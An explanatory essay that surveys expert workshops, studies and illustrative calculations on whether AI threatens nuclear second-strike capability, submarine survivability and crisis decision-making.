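# Does AI Undermine Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability?

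## Strategic stability and what expert workshops concluded about AI

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons, which nine states now have. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that performs tasks that once required human cognition, could affect deterrence mainly by helping a state find a rival's hidden weapons and by changing how leaders and their staffs judge events in a crisis. Since about 2017, a growing number of scholars have asked whether AI would make the nuclear balance more or less stable. No one has observed AI in a nuclear crisis, so much of the early evidence is the reasoned opinion of experts who met to discuss it.

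A deterrent threat is only as strong as the chance that the state making it would still retaliate after being struck first. Suppose a state keeps all its missiles in silos, and its rival knows where every silo is. With enough accurate warheads, the rival could destroy them in one attack and face no reply. The vulnerable state lacks second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Because it knows this, it will feel some pressure in any serious dispute to fire its missiles before it loses them.

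Countries usually protect their nuclear weapons by hiding them. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) recounts that improvements in accuracy made silos vulnerable long ago, so the United States, Russia and China put missiles on submarines and on mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire a ballistic missile and survive by moving and hiding. A counterforce attack is aimed at an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems instead of its cities. Deterrence between the big powers rests on the belief that such an attack would miss too many of these targets.

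Geist and Lohn argue that AI could do harm without destroying that belief outright, if it made retaliation doubtful at just one level of conflict. The doubt would first affect American promises to defend allies, because a threat to risk one's own cities for somebody else's is much harder to believe than a threat to avenge them. Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, reckoned that five per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took ninety-five per cent.

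### Three kinds of stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate a crisis or build up their forces. Geist and Lohn divide it by time scale. First-strike stability holds when no state can launch a surprise attack without expecting devastating retaliation. Crisis stability holds when a confrontation does not itself push either side to escalate or strike first. Arms-race stability, which plays out over years, holds when neither side gains by expanding or changing its arsenal.

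These goals conflict, as automatic retaliation shows. If a state sets its missiles to launch automatically when its sensors detect an attack, an enemy can no longer hope to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders before they give the order or by striking while they hesitate, so first-strike stability improves. But in a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both sides move nuclear forces to show resolve while watching each other for signs of attack. With automatic retaliation in place, a manoeuvre that looks like an attack, or a false alarm like the one from Soviet sensors in 1983, would start a war that nobody chose or could stop. Geist and Lohn call such a system "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis.

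Launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack but before any warhead has landed, raises a similar but milder difficulty. Around 2000, Russia expected its mobile launchers to survive an attack. Geist and Lohn think that fear of American tracking has since pushed it back towards large missiles in silos, which it would have to fire while an attack was under way. They are inferring Russian motives, though a loud debate in the Russian military press gives them some support. If they are right, fear that American sensors could track the launchers made crises more dangerous before anyone had shown that the sensors could do so.

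### Risk without accident or misuse

In *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the political scientist Allan Dafoe lists great-power war, possibly nuclear, among four sources of catastrophic risk from AI. The other three are entrenched totalitarianism, superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values, and a slow erosion of values under competition. Dafoe writes that war could start because AI gave a state an extreme first-strike advantage or threatened a shift in power large enough to tempt a rival into preventive war. It could also start because a crisis became too complex and too fast for people to manage.

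Dafoe's most exact statement is in section 3.2, on the field of AI safety. He separates accident risks, the undesired results of a particular, intentionally designed system, from systemic risks, which emerge among competing and cooperating agents and which new forms of AI can amplify. His example of a systemic risk is inadvertent nuclear war. AI could make such a war more likely, even without accident or misuse, by rapidly shifting crucial strategic parameters before people had developed the understandings, norms and institutions to compensate. Earlier in the agenda he lists some of these parameters, including the security of nuclear retaliation, the balance between offence and defence, and the stability of crisis escalation.

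A system for tracking missile launchers could therefore pass every engineering test, follow its operators' commands perfectly and still make war more likely because of what the rival concludes from its existence. Better software would not remove this danger. How quickly a capability arrives matters a great deal, since one that took thirty years would leave time to redesign forces or negotiate limits.

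Dafoe offered this as a possibility and did not quantify it. His section on near-term security challenges covers autonomous weapons, cyber-operations and influence campaigns, but not nuclear weapons. He is more specific about pathways in the slides for his talk *Governing the AI Revolution*, where he lists autonomous escalation, counterforce vulnerability created by AI intelligence, cyber-operations and drones, and autonomous nuclear retaliation, especially in combination with hypersonic weapons. He classes all of these as near-term AI, so the concern does not depend on AI that is smarter than humans.

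### How the experts divided

Dafoe cited Geist and Lohn for the detailed argument. Their study reports on three workshops that RAND, an American research organisation, held in May and June 2017 to examine how AI might stabilise or destabilise the nuclear balance by 2040. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica. Nineteen met in San Francisco, including prominent figures from AI laboratories and nuclear-weapon experts from the national laboratories. Fifteen met in Arlington, Virginia, including people from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department.

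The Santa Monica group began with politics because it assumed that the future world order is easier to foresee than the future of AI. The organisers supplied scenarios: the New START treaty, which capped American and Russian strategic forces, collapses and Russia pulls ahead; China reaches parity; Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons successfully against an Indian invasion; a dying North Korean regime attacks its neighbours. Participants then specified each side's forces and looked for uses of AI that would tempt the states involved. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would tend to destabilise a standoff, and that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter.

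The participants considered four futures for AI: a plateau once then-current techniques matured, continuous incremental progress, a "limited breakout" (a sudden jump that still leaves machines inferior to people in some respects), and superintelligence that far outmatches people. Geist and Lohn set aside the plateau, which would change little, and superintelligence, which would make nuclear strategy a side issue. They concentrated on the other two, which they judged would look much alike by 2040, with AI highly capable but still fallible. AI has since advanced too far for a plateau near its 2017 abilities to remain possible.

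Geist and Lohn found three camps within those middle futures. The Complacents, who tended to know more about technology than about strategy, doubted that AI could do the tasks that would upset the strategic balance. They reasoned that data on hidden launchers are scarce and decoys are plentiful. They also thought that judging whether an enemy is about to escalate is so broad a problem that a machine that could do it better than people could do nearly everything better.

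Alarmists expected AI to reveal the location of existing nuclear forces or otherwise upset the strategic balance, and some wanted to keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions altogether. A few had worked on earlier attempts to automate such decisions and remembered how badly the programs performed. Their strongest argument is that a state that believes its launchers are visible will consider striking first or building more missiles, even if the belief is false.

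The Subversionists started from how easily an adversary can deceive machine learning. Changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier label it as whatever the attacker chooses. An enemy can also corrupt the data from which a system learns, or behave for years in ways that teach it a false pattern. A state may trust its second strike again if it is confident that it can fool the software used to find its missiles, but an attacker who is confident of fooling the other side's warning software may decide that a first strike is feasible.

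Participants in the San Francisco workshop disagreed about whether AI could track and target retaliatory forces. A subgroup dominated by nuclear-security experts concluded that it could. The subgroup that disagreed included a prominent specialist in generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one network learns to produce fakes that another cannot tell from the real thing. In Arlington, the policy practitioners suggested attacking the sensors and communications that feed such a system rather than the AI itself. They reached no consensus on adversarial deception, possibly because most of them did not know the methods.

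### Points of agreement

Participants across the camps accepted that AI could seriously undermine strategic stability by 2040, but they disagreed about how and why, even within the same profession.

A second project also supported the claim that belief alone can do the damage. Between 2018 and 2020, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ran workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, each focused on its own region, and another in New York that brought the regions together. Contributors came from Russia, China, India and Pakistan as well as the West. The final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), found that a rival's investment in AI, even outside the nuclear field, could make a state fear for its future second-strike capability and lead it to raise the alert status of its weapons or automate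 its launch policy. Both studies use missile defence as a precedent, because states reacted to those programmes without waiting for proof that the interceptors worked. The two studies are not fully independent, since Boulanin and colleagues cite the RAND study as one of the few earlier works on the subject.

RAND's participants also agreed that the riskiest period comes immediately after AI makes a new capability possible, when users still misjudge its limits and errors are likely. They expected the system to become more reliable later, or at least its failings to become familiar, and thought it might eventually make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. This fits Dafoe's concern with speed and is plausible for software that advises leaders. It is less convincing for software that finds missile launchers, because such software threatens a country's second-strike capability more once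 it is reliable. The claim also assumes that new capabilities arrive far enough apart for each to become reliable or familiar before the next, and if they don't, the dangerous period may not end.

Boulanin and colleagues hypothesized that AI's effect would differ from region to region, depending on the size of arsenals, the speed of adoption and the maturity of the rivalry. Where one side already dominates, its use of AI could further compromise the weaker state's deterrent. AI might instead restore mutual vulnerability if the weaker state used it, and between roughly equal forces it might even help both sides accept that condition. But few rivalries are isolated from the others. Geist and Lohn note American interest in tracking a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers. Russia and China fear that the same tools would mature into a threat to their own launchers.

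RAND's experts argued that AI could be stabilising. More reliable early warning would ease the conflict between guaranteeing retaliation and avoiding a response to a false alarm. Better intelligence would make a secret build-up harder and might let states feel safe with smaller arsenals. But Geist and Lohn attach demanding conditions: equal access to the technology, rivals with benign intentions, and justified confidence in the system's performance. An aggressor that felt sure it could predict the other side's reactions might also take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

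SIPRI's press release *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk* is less alarming about outcomes than its title might suggest. SIPRI warned against premature adoption because no reliable method existed for verifying that machine-learning systems are safe, but it expected nuclear forces to adopt AI slowly and steadily. It found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use, and judged that political tension, poor communication and misread signals would matter at least as much.

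They recommended, from easiest to hardest, that states build a shared and realistic picture of the danger, publish more about their military AI, work together on problems such as AI safety, and agree on concrete limits. Boulanin and colleagues thought a ban on fully automated nuclear command and control was conceivable. They also proposed that early-warning systems use more than one type of sensor, with different recognition algorithms, and that trained people verify the systems' warnings.

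### From nuclear forces to conventional war

On 22 and 23 September 2025, SIPRI held another workshop in Stockholm for diplomats and experts, including people from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. They worked through three scenarios and asked whether military AI creates new risks of escalation or worsens old ones. SIPRI said a publication would follow, but its list of AI papers, whose latest entry dates from February 2026, does not include it.

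The emphasis had moved since 2020. The earlier project gave much of its attention to nuclear forces themselves, from early warning to the delivery of weapons. In June, SIPRI (2025) published a preparatory paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, which stressed AI outside those forces. It examined autonomy in weapons with counterforce potential and decision-support systems, which analyse a situation or recommend actions to a human who decides. If such tools push commanders to react faster, the chance of miscalculation may rise, and a conventional war could escalate as a result. A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear use, like the one the United States and China made in 2024, does not remove this risk.

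The politics had changed as well. In May 2025 India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes this as a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers. New START expired in February 2026, after the Stockholm meeting, and nothing has replaced it, so part of RAND's first scenario has come true. Perry World House still sees more room for agreement on AI in the nuclear domain than on many related problems. In October 2025 SIPRI reported that states generally accept the importance of human control over nuclear decisions but have no common definition of it.

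### The weight of expert opinion

Geist and Lohn do not estimate the probability of nuclear war, with or without AI. Their study rests on the arguments of three small groups, apart from RAND's earlier model of attacks on mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn suspected that the AI engineers who took part cared more about safety than most of their profession, which would leave the Complacents underrepresented. Agreement among people chosen this way is weak evidence about the size of the risk. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues described claims about AI's net effects as informed speculation, because nuclear-armed states had disclosed so little.

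The disagreements are more useful because they show which claims someone could check. Whether a state can fool image-recognition software often enough to keep its launchers safe depends on sensors, decoys and warhead flight times. The nineteen people at the San Francisco workshop could not settle that question by discussion.

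## Calculations of whether AI could expose missiles and submarines

To disarm a rival, an attacker has to see each nuclear weapon, recognise it and hit it before it moves. AI suits some of these tasks very well, but it helps much less with those that depend on how fast a missile flies or how far sound carries under water.

### From sighting to strike

An attack on a mobile launcher takes five steps. A satellite, aircraft or drone must detect something that might be a launcher. An analyst or a program must then identify it, since it could be an ordinary lorry or a decoy. The attacker must track it, pass its location to a weapon, and strike before the launcher drives away.

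AI helps most with identification. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs*, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training an algorithm. As early as the late 1980s, according to Geist and Lohn, an American project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile launchers.

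Tracking mobile missiles depends more on sensors than on software. Software can link scattered sightings and predict where a launcher will go next, but it cannot observe the launcher during a gap in satellite coverage. A crew can wait under a bridge or in a tunnel, then move a short distance at night or under cloud. Radar satellites can detect launchers in both conditions, but only while overhead. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald argues that earlier scholars underestimated the difficulty of tracking because they assumed crews would operate their missiles badly. He concludes that simple changes in how crews operate the missiles make them survivable today, and that technical countermeasures could keep them survivable into the near future.

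Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, stresses the last two steps in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He points out that an attacker needs more than a launcher's location at one moment. It has to follow every launcher across a large country at once and send the positions to its weapons, which then need time to arrive. AI can speed up the processing, but it cannot make a jammed radio link work.

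### Flight time and lethal radius

Geist and Lohn took their figures from unpublished work by two RAND researchers, Brien Alkire and Jim Powers. The model combines limits on sensing and image processing with the speed and destructive radius of each weapon. If its warheads took ten minutes to arrive, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads to cover one launcher, or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from close by. Conventional weapons become practical only when they are launched from a few minutes away.

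A simplified example, not RAND's, shows why time matters so much. Suppose a launcher drives at 1 km a minute in an unknown direction. After t minutes it is somewhere within a circle of radius t km. A weapon that destroys everything within r km covers an area of πr², so the attacker needs at least (t/r)² shots, rounded up, to cover the launcher's circle.

| Minutes since the last known position | Shots needed, lethal radius 5 km | Shots needed, lethal radius 0.1 km |
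|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 900 |

The larger radius represents a powerful nuclear weapon and the smaller a conventional one. The figures are minimums for an open plain. Circles must overlap to cover a larger circle completely, so the four-shot case would actually take seven. In practice, roads and terrain would limit where the launcher could go, which would reduce the number of shots needed.

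The area an attacker must cover depends on how far the target can move after the weapon receives its last position update, which may come well after launch. If a sensor network sends a correction when a steerable missile is three minutes from impact, the attacker must cover only the area the target could reach in three minutes, not ten. This is the main way faster image analysis could reduce the number of warheads needed. For a single shot with a lethal radius of 100 metres, however, the last update would have to arrive within six seconds of impact, so the weapon would in effect have to find the target itself. Geist and Lohn likewise conclude that only extremely sophisticated guidance in the final phase would substantially reduce the ordnance required.

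An attacker with a large arsenal can also make up for poor information by using more warheads. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American space radar could persistently track China's DF-31 missiles, but he thought their survival was still not guaranteed because the United States had so many weapons. Better tracking would shrink the area an attacker had to bombard, so the same arsenal could threaten more launchers.

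RAND found that an attacker needs weapons close to the launchers even when its AI is good, so the preparations would be visible. The defender would find it frightening to see new forces gathering around its borders. Geist and Lohn estimate that the attacker's opportunities would last only minutes, which would press it to act when one arose. They suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance away, and inspectors could count missile bases much more easily than algorithms.

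### The odds of destroying everything

An attacker that can probably destroy any one launcher may still be unlikely to destroy a whole force. Suppose a country has 50 launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker then has about an 8 per cent chance (0.95^50) of destroying all of them, and on average 2.5 launchers survive. If the chance per launcher is 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 50 rises to about 60 per cent, and on average 0.5 survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 50, the attacker would need about a 99.8 per cent chance against each.

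Failures in a real attack would probably not be independent. If the attacker uses the same software to recognise every launcher, a decoy that fools it in one place will fool it elsewhere. In the extreme case, a single hidden flaw determines the whole outcome, so the attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 50 launchers and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still 2.5. Compared with independent failures, the chance of destroying every launcher rises from 8 to 95 per cent, but the risk of facing the entire force also rises, from almost zero to 5 per cent.

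Correlation therefore helps an attacker willing to gamble, but it should worry a cautious government. It also makes the odds harder to estimate. An attacker could measure an independent error rate through many small trials, but a shared flaw may appear only in the real operation, and no state can rehearse a disarming strike against its rival's actual forces. Winter-Levy makes the same point about submarines and computer networks. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept without question an AI system's report that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons.

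### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets for an attacker. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. An attacker that missed even one could face retaliation with as many as 200 warheads.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) gives the most detailed public explanation of why software has trouble detecting submarines. A sonar program must repeatedly classify faint signals as either a submarine or noise, and making it sensitive enough to miss fewer submarines also produces more false alarms. A search over a large area may involve millions of these classifications an hour. For example, if a program wrongly reported a submarine once in every 10,000 classifications, a million classifications an hour would produce 100 false alarms an hour and perhaps no real submarine. Larger sensor arrays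 and longer listening times help, but the ocean distorts sound in ways that limit the improvement.

Submarines are also harder to find because they move. A searcher with a perfect sensor who sweeps an area in parallel strips will certainly find a stationary object, but a submarine can move into a strip that has already been searched. In the standard formula for random search, the chance of detection after time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the time a complete sweep would take. The chance is 63 per cent after one such period and 95 per cent after three, and it never reaches 100. After detecting the submarines, the attacker would still have to follow every one of them until the moment of the strike.

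Placing sensors in narrow passages avoids some of this searching. Russian submarines heading for the open Atlantic pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where a network of sensors could give early or even real-time warning. Horowitz accepts that AI could improve such tracking, but he thinks watching the passages properly would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to advance as well as AI. Underwater drones might follow a submarine beyond the passage, but they would have to be quiet, they have little room for power supplies, and they cannot easily report what they find because radio does not travel far under water.

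*China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz's (2026) testimony to a commission of the US Congress, describes a network called Transparent Ocean that China is developing to detect submarines. It would include seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, with an AI layer called the "Deep Blue Brain" to combine their data. Chinese researchers have also tested a drone-mounted quantum sensor meant to detect the magnetic disturbance of a passing submarine. Horowitz considers the network a threat to American undersea superiority over time, particularly near China's coast, but he thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent.

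The newest assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), is more definite. It examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, can improve detection. Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Changes in the sea may also help hide them, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

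Others have predicted the opposite. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), from the Australian National University, looked 30 years ahead and judged that missile submarines were likely to lose their advantages. Asia Times reports that a researcher named Stupples forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also reports Chinese articles claiming that a layered detection system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, reply that such a system would need many connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on how each target sounds.

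Stefanick and Sanchez currently make the stronger case because they explain which step fails and why. But both rely on public information, and navies keep their best detection methods secret. During parts of the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realised, though never well enough for a disarming strike.

Geography also makes some fleets more vulnerable than others. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home in protected waters called bastions, where their sensors, mines and aircraft can threaten intruders. Stefanick argues that new technology will favour this defence, since a country can install and maintain sensors more easily near its shores than near a rival's. But in a conventional war, an American submarine hunting Chinese attack submarines in a bastion might also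 come across missile submarines, and China could take this for an attempt to disarm it.

### Missile defence and command links

An attacker could tolerate an average of 2.5 surviving launchers if its interceptors could stop their missiles. AI might help by predicting trajectories and separating warheads from decoys, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that this would be enough against Russia or China. Warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, decoys cost less than interceptors, and a rival can stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data used to train a system. Winter-Levy cites a possible price of 3.5 trillion dollars over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. These estimates concern defence against a full arsenal. A defence that fails against hundreds of missiles might do much better against the few left after a successful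 first strike, which is why Russia and China watch such programmes closely.

A cyberattack might instead block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, and also the hardest to assess. The American command system has more than 150 components, some of which use different software or no digital technology at all. Malware might gain time for other parts of an attack, but the attacker could test it only against a model of the target, and a country that found it might conclude that a first strike had begun. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the state has been destroyed, so cutting the link to London would not reliably prevent retaliation.

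### Decoys and deception

The defender can make the attacker's data worse. In another purely illustrative calculation, 50 launchers hide among 450 convincing decoys, and the attacker needs three warheads for each target. The decoys raise the number of warheads needed from 150 to 1,500, close to the New START treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Other measures include netting over roads, jamming, and underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. Many of these measures are cheap, and a country that is behind in AI can still use them.

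Geist and Lohn note that an enemy can fool a machine-learning system with deceptive inputs without having access to it. Deceiving a network of real sensors is harder than altering a single digital image, because a decoy may have to look right on radar, give off the right heat and move like a launcher at the same time. Software can learn to recognise decoys, but the defender can then change them, and the attacker may not find out whether its training data are out of date until it is too late.

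Edward Geist went further in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his argument that AI may help those who deceive more than those who search, and so act as a "fog of war machine" that allows nuclear deterrence to hold. But deception that hides missile launchers can also hide preparations for an attack, and a government that cannot tell what its rival is doing may assume the worst. Some countermeasures are dangerous in themselves. Destroying a satellite would open a gap in coverage for launchers to move through, but in a crisis it could look like the start of a war.

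### Why belief can be enough

A defender can feel threatened by a strike that might succeed, even though an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success to launch it. In the example of the 50 launchers, raising reliability by four percentage points turned a probable failure into a probable success. The defending government will not know which outcome its rival can expect, and the attacker may not know either.

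This supports the Alarmists' argument, from RAND's workshops, that a tracking system can be destabilising even if it does not work. Geist and Lohn add that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already works. The owner of a tracking system could also use the rival's fear to extract concessions without attacking, and would have little reason to correct the rival if it overestimated the system.

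This argument is sound within limits, but it does not make every boast about AI dangerous. The defender's own engineers can test its decoys and measure the noise of its submarines. A frightened government can also respond without threatening anyone, for example by moving its launchers more often. But it can order launch on warning much sooner than it can build a quieter submarine, which takes years.

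### If AI advances much faster

Most of these assessments assume that defenders will have time to adapt, but a scenario in a paper published by OpenAI does not. In that scenario, by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. The United States plans its Columbia-class submarines on the assumption that they will stay hidden for decades. The paper presents the scenario to motivate discussion and does not claim that a tenfold rate is likely.

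Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker has the cost advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 for the leading country alone, that country gains the advantage when defending. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, it could afford satellites to find submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival could build more missiles, but each would cost more than the means to defeat it.

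The price cut is the weakest part of the argument. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of between two and a little over three. A tenfold cut would also require removing most production costs. Pimpale argues that parts are overpriced too, since an instrument that sells for more than 100,000 dollars may contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. That may be true of satellites made in small numbers, but a fleet of tens of thousands of interceptors would already spread design costs over many units, so materials, factories and launches would make up a larger share of the total.

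Pimpale also relies on sensors whose performance is in doubt. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a submarine's wake on the surface, but Stefanick found no available evidence that they can reliably track a deep, slow submarine. Pimpale's laser satellites would need clear weather and would reach down about 200 metres. He accepts that only drones could track submarines continuously, and he expects AI to solve what he considers the main problem, operating without a human. Horowitz puts more weight on power and communication. If Horowitz is right, a drone with better AI would still run out of battery or fail to report in time, unless AI also speeds up research on those problems.

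Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive AI progress that leaves time for countermeasures, but Lalwani says a very fast takeoff could change that. Nobody can rule out an entirely new detection method. Even then, the leading country would have to build the sensors and weapons and deploy them around its rival, which would give the rival some warning.

The rival's response to the warning could be the larger danger. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build AI as capable as the best human experts in every field could completely dominate the others. But they point out that if governments believe it could, they have a reason to go to war before a rival builds such AI. Pimpale's list of options for a country falling behind includes sabotaging the leader's AI training and disrupting its supply of chips. These would work only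 if the country acted early, before anyone could know whether its submarines were at risk.

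## Arguments and experiments on decisions in a nuclear crisis

A leader who receives a warning of nuclear attack may have only minutes to decide whether it is true and how to respond. Scholars disagree about whether AI would give that leader more time or less, and about how much people would trust a machine's advice. Researchers have tested the question of trust in experiments.

### Less time or more

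Armed forces want AI partly because it could let them find targets and react faster than an opponent. In a June 2025 paper on how this speed could turn a conventional war nuclear, SIPRI pointed out that conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. For example, American early-warning satellites watch for both conventional and nuclear attacks, so the United States might respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

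SIPRI also warned that opaque recommendations from a decision-support system can bias a leader towards acting. A human adviser who recommends a strike can give reasons and answer questions. If software gives only a conclusion, the leader has little to examine and may find it hard to justify waiting.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz writes that a country might fear losing a fast conventional war before its leaders could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning or use pre-delegation, which gives commanders advance authority to launch if they lose contact with the leadership. Either policy makes retaliation more certain but also makes a mistake harder to stop.

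But he also argues that software that recognised a missile launch sooner could give the leader more time to check whether an alarm was false. He adds that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat and short deadlines, and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation.

Both effects could occur together, since a country might detect a launch a minute sooner and still find itself in a much faster conventional war. Faster detection has limited value because it cannot lengthen a missile's flight, which is short between neighbours such as India and Pakistan. The extra time also helps only if procedures reserve it for checking the warning, because a government that fears losing its missiles could use it to launch earlier.

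### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, signalled an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine, although other people would still have had to order a launch.

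Oko did not use machine learning, but better software would only partly solve the problem Petrov faced. Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days there would be about 10 attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 100 false alarms. About 9 per cent of alarms would therefore be real.

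In general, the chance that an alarm is real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the daily chance of an attack, d the share of attacks detected and f the daily chance of a false alarm. Changing one figure at a time gives very different results:

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The system detects every attack | 9% |
| False alarms fall to 1 in 100,000 a day | 50% |
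| The chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000 a day | 91% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal more than perfect detection, which hardly helps. The last row is the most troubling because no sensor measures the chance of an attack, so officers have to judge it from the political situation. In a crisis they would have good reason to believe an alarm they would dismiss in peacetime, and they would be most likely to believe a false one if they overestimated the danger.

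A few extra minutes could be valuable if they allow time to check a second sensor. Suppose that sensor is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. If it also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from 9 to 99.9 per cent. If it reports no attack, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent. Even with the crisis figure of 91 per cent, a second sensor that reported no attack would bring the chance down to 9 per cent. But if the same program interprets the data from both sensors, one flaw could produce both alarms.

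### Training without attacks

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, but there is no large record of nuclear attacks. Horowitz points out that an early-warning program would have to train on simulated data, which could leave hidden flaws and might lead to unpredictable errors in situations its training did not cover. Missile tests and space launches provide data on real launches, but not on how a rival would disguise a mass attack.

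It would also be hard to prove that the finished system was reliable. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms occur on fewer than one day in 10,000, engineers would have to run the system for about 82 years without a false alarm. They could test it faster on recorded or simulated data, but the result would depend on how well those data represented the real world.

Geist and Lohn's study for RAND also considered AI as a trusted adviser to leaders deciding whether to escalate. Such a system could be dangerous even without any connection to the missiles, because an enemy that misled it could influence the people who relied on it. An enemy preparing an attack would want the adviser to reassure them, while a third country that wanted two rivals to fight would want it to alarm them. Years of good advice would not rule out either kind of deception, since a country might wait for a critical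 crisis before misleading the system.

### Horowitz's three stages

Horowitz tries to reconcile the hopeful and fearful arguments by assigning them to different stages in a technology's life. He calls the first stage the automation bias period. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over better evidence or one's own judgement, and it is most likely when people overestimate how well a system works. In one of his examples, from 2003, misplaced confidence in the identification system of Patriot missile batteries led to attacks on friendly aircraft.

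A trust gap follows accidents or disappointments, when the system improves but people trust it less than they should. Horowitz compares this to the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loaders were mature. In a nuclear crisis, officers might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. In the final stage, called calibration, knowledge and experience bring trust into line with performance.

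Horowitz accepts that real systems may not pass neatly through these stages, and that a small trust gap might be a useful safeguard in early warning. A bigger difficulty is that calibration requires feedback. An analyst who uses AI to identify vehicles can check many results every week. But the early-warning system in the example above gives a false alarm only about once in 27 years, so an officer could become very familiar with it over a whole career without seeing it fail or learning when to doubt it.

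Horowitz also argues that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI, because they have less need for fast but unreliable systems. He expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. Autocrats who distrust their own soldiers might also accept more risk. Boulanin and colleagues likewise expected states that feared losing their second-strike capability to be more inclined to automate. The Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system, which was meant to ensure retaliation if the leadership died, fits this prediction. But a single case is weak evidence, and Horowitz himself treats the question as open.

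### Experiments on people

The basic evidence for automation bias comes from ordinary monitoring tasks. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which participants given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people who worked without automation. They missed events the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. An officer watching for missiles would also use a system that nearly always works, but would know how much depended on the answer and might therefore take more care.

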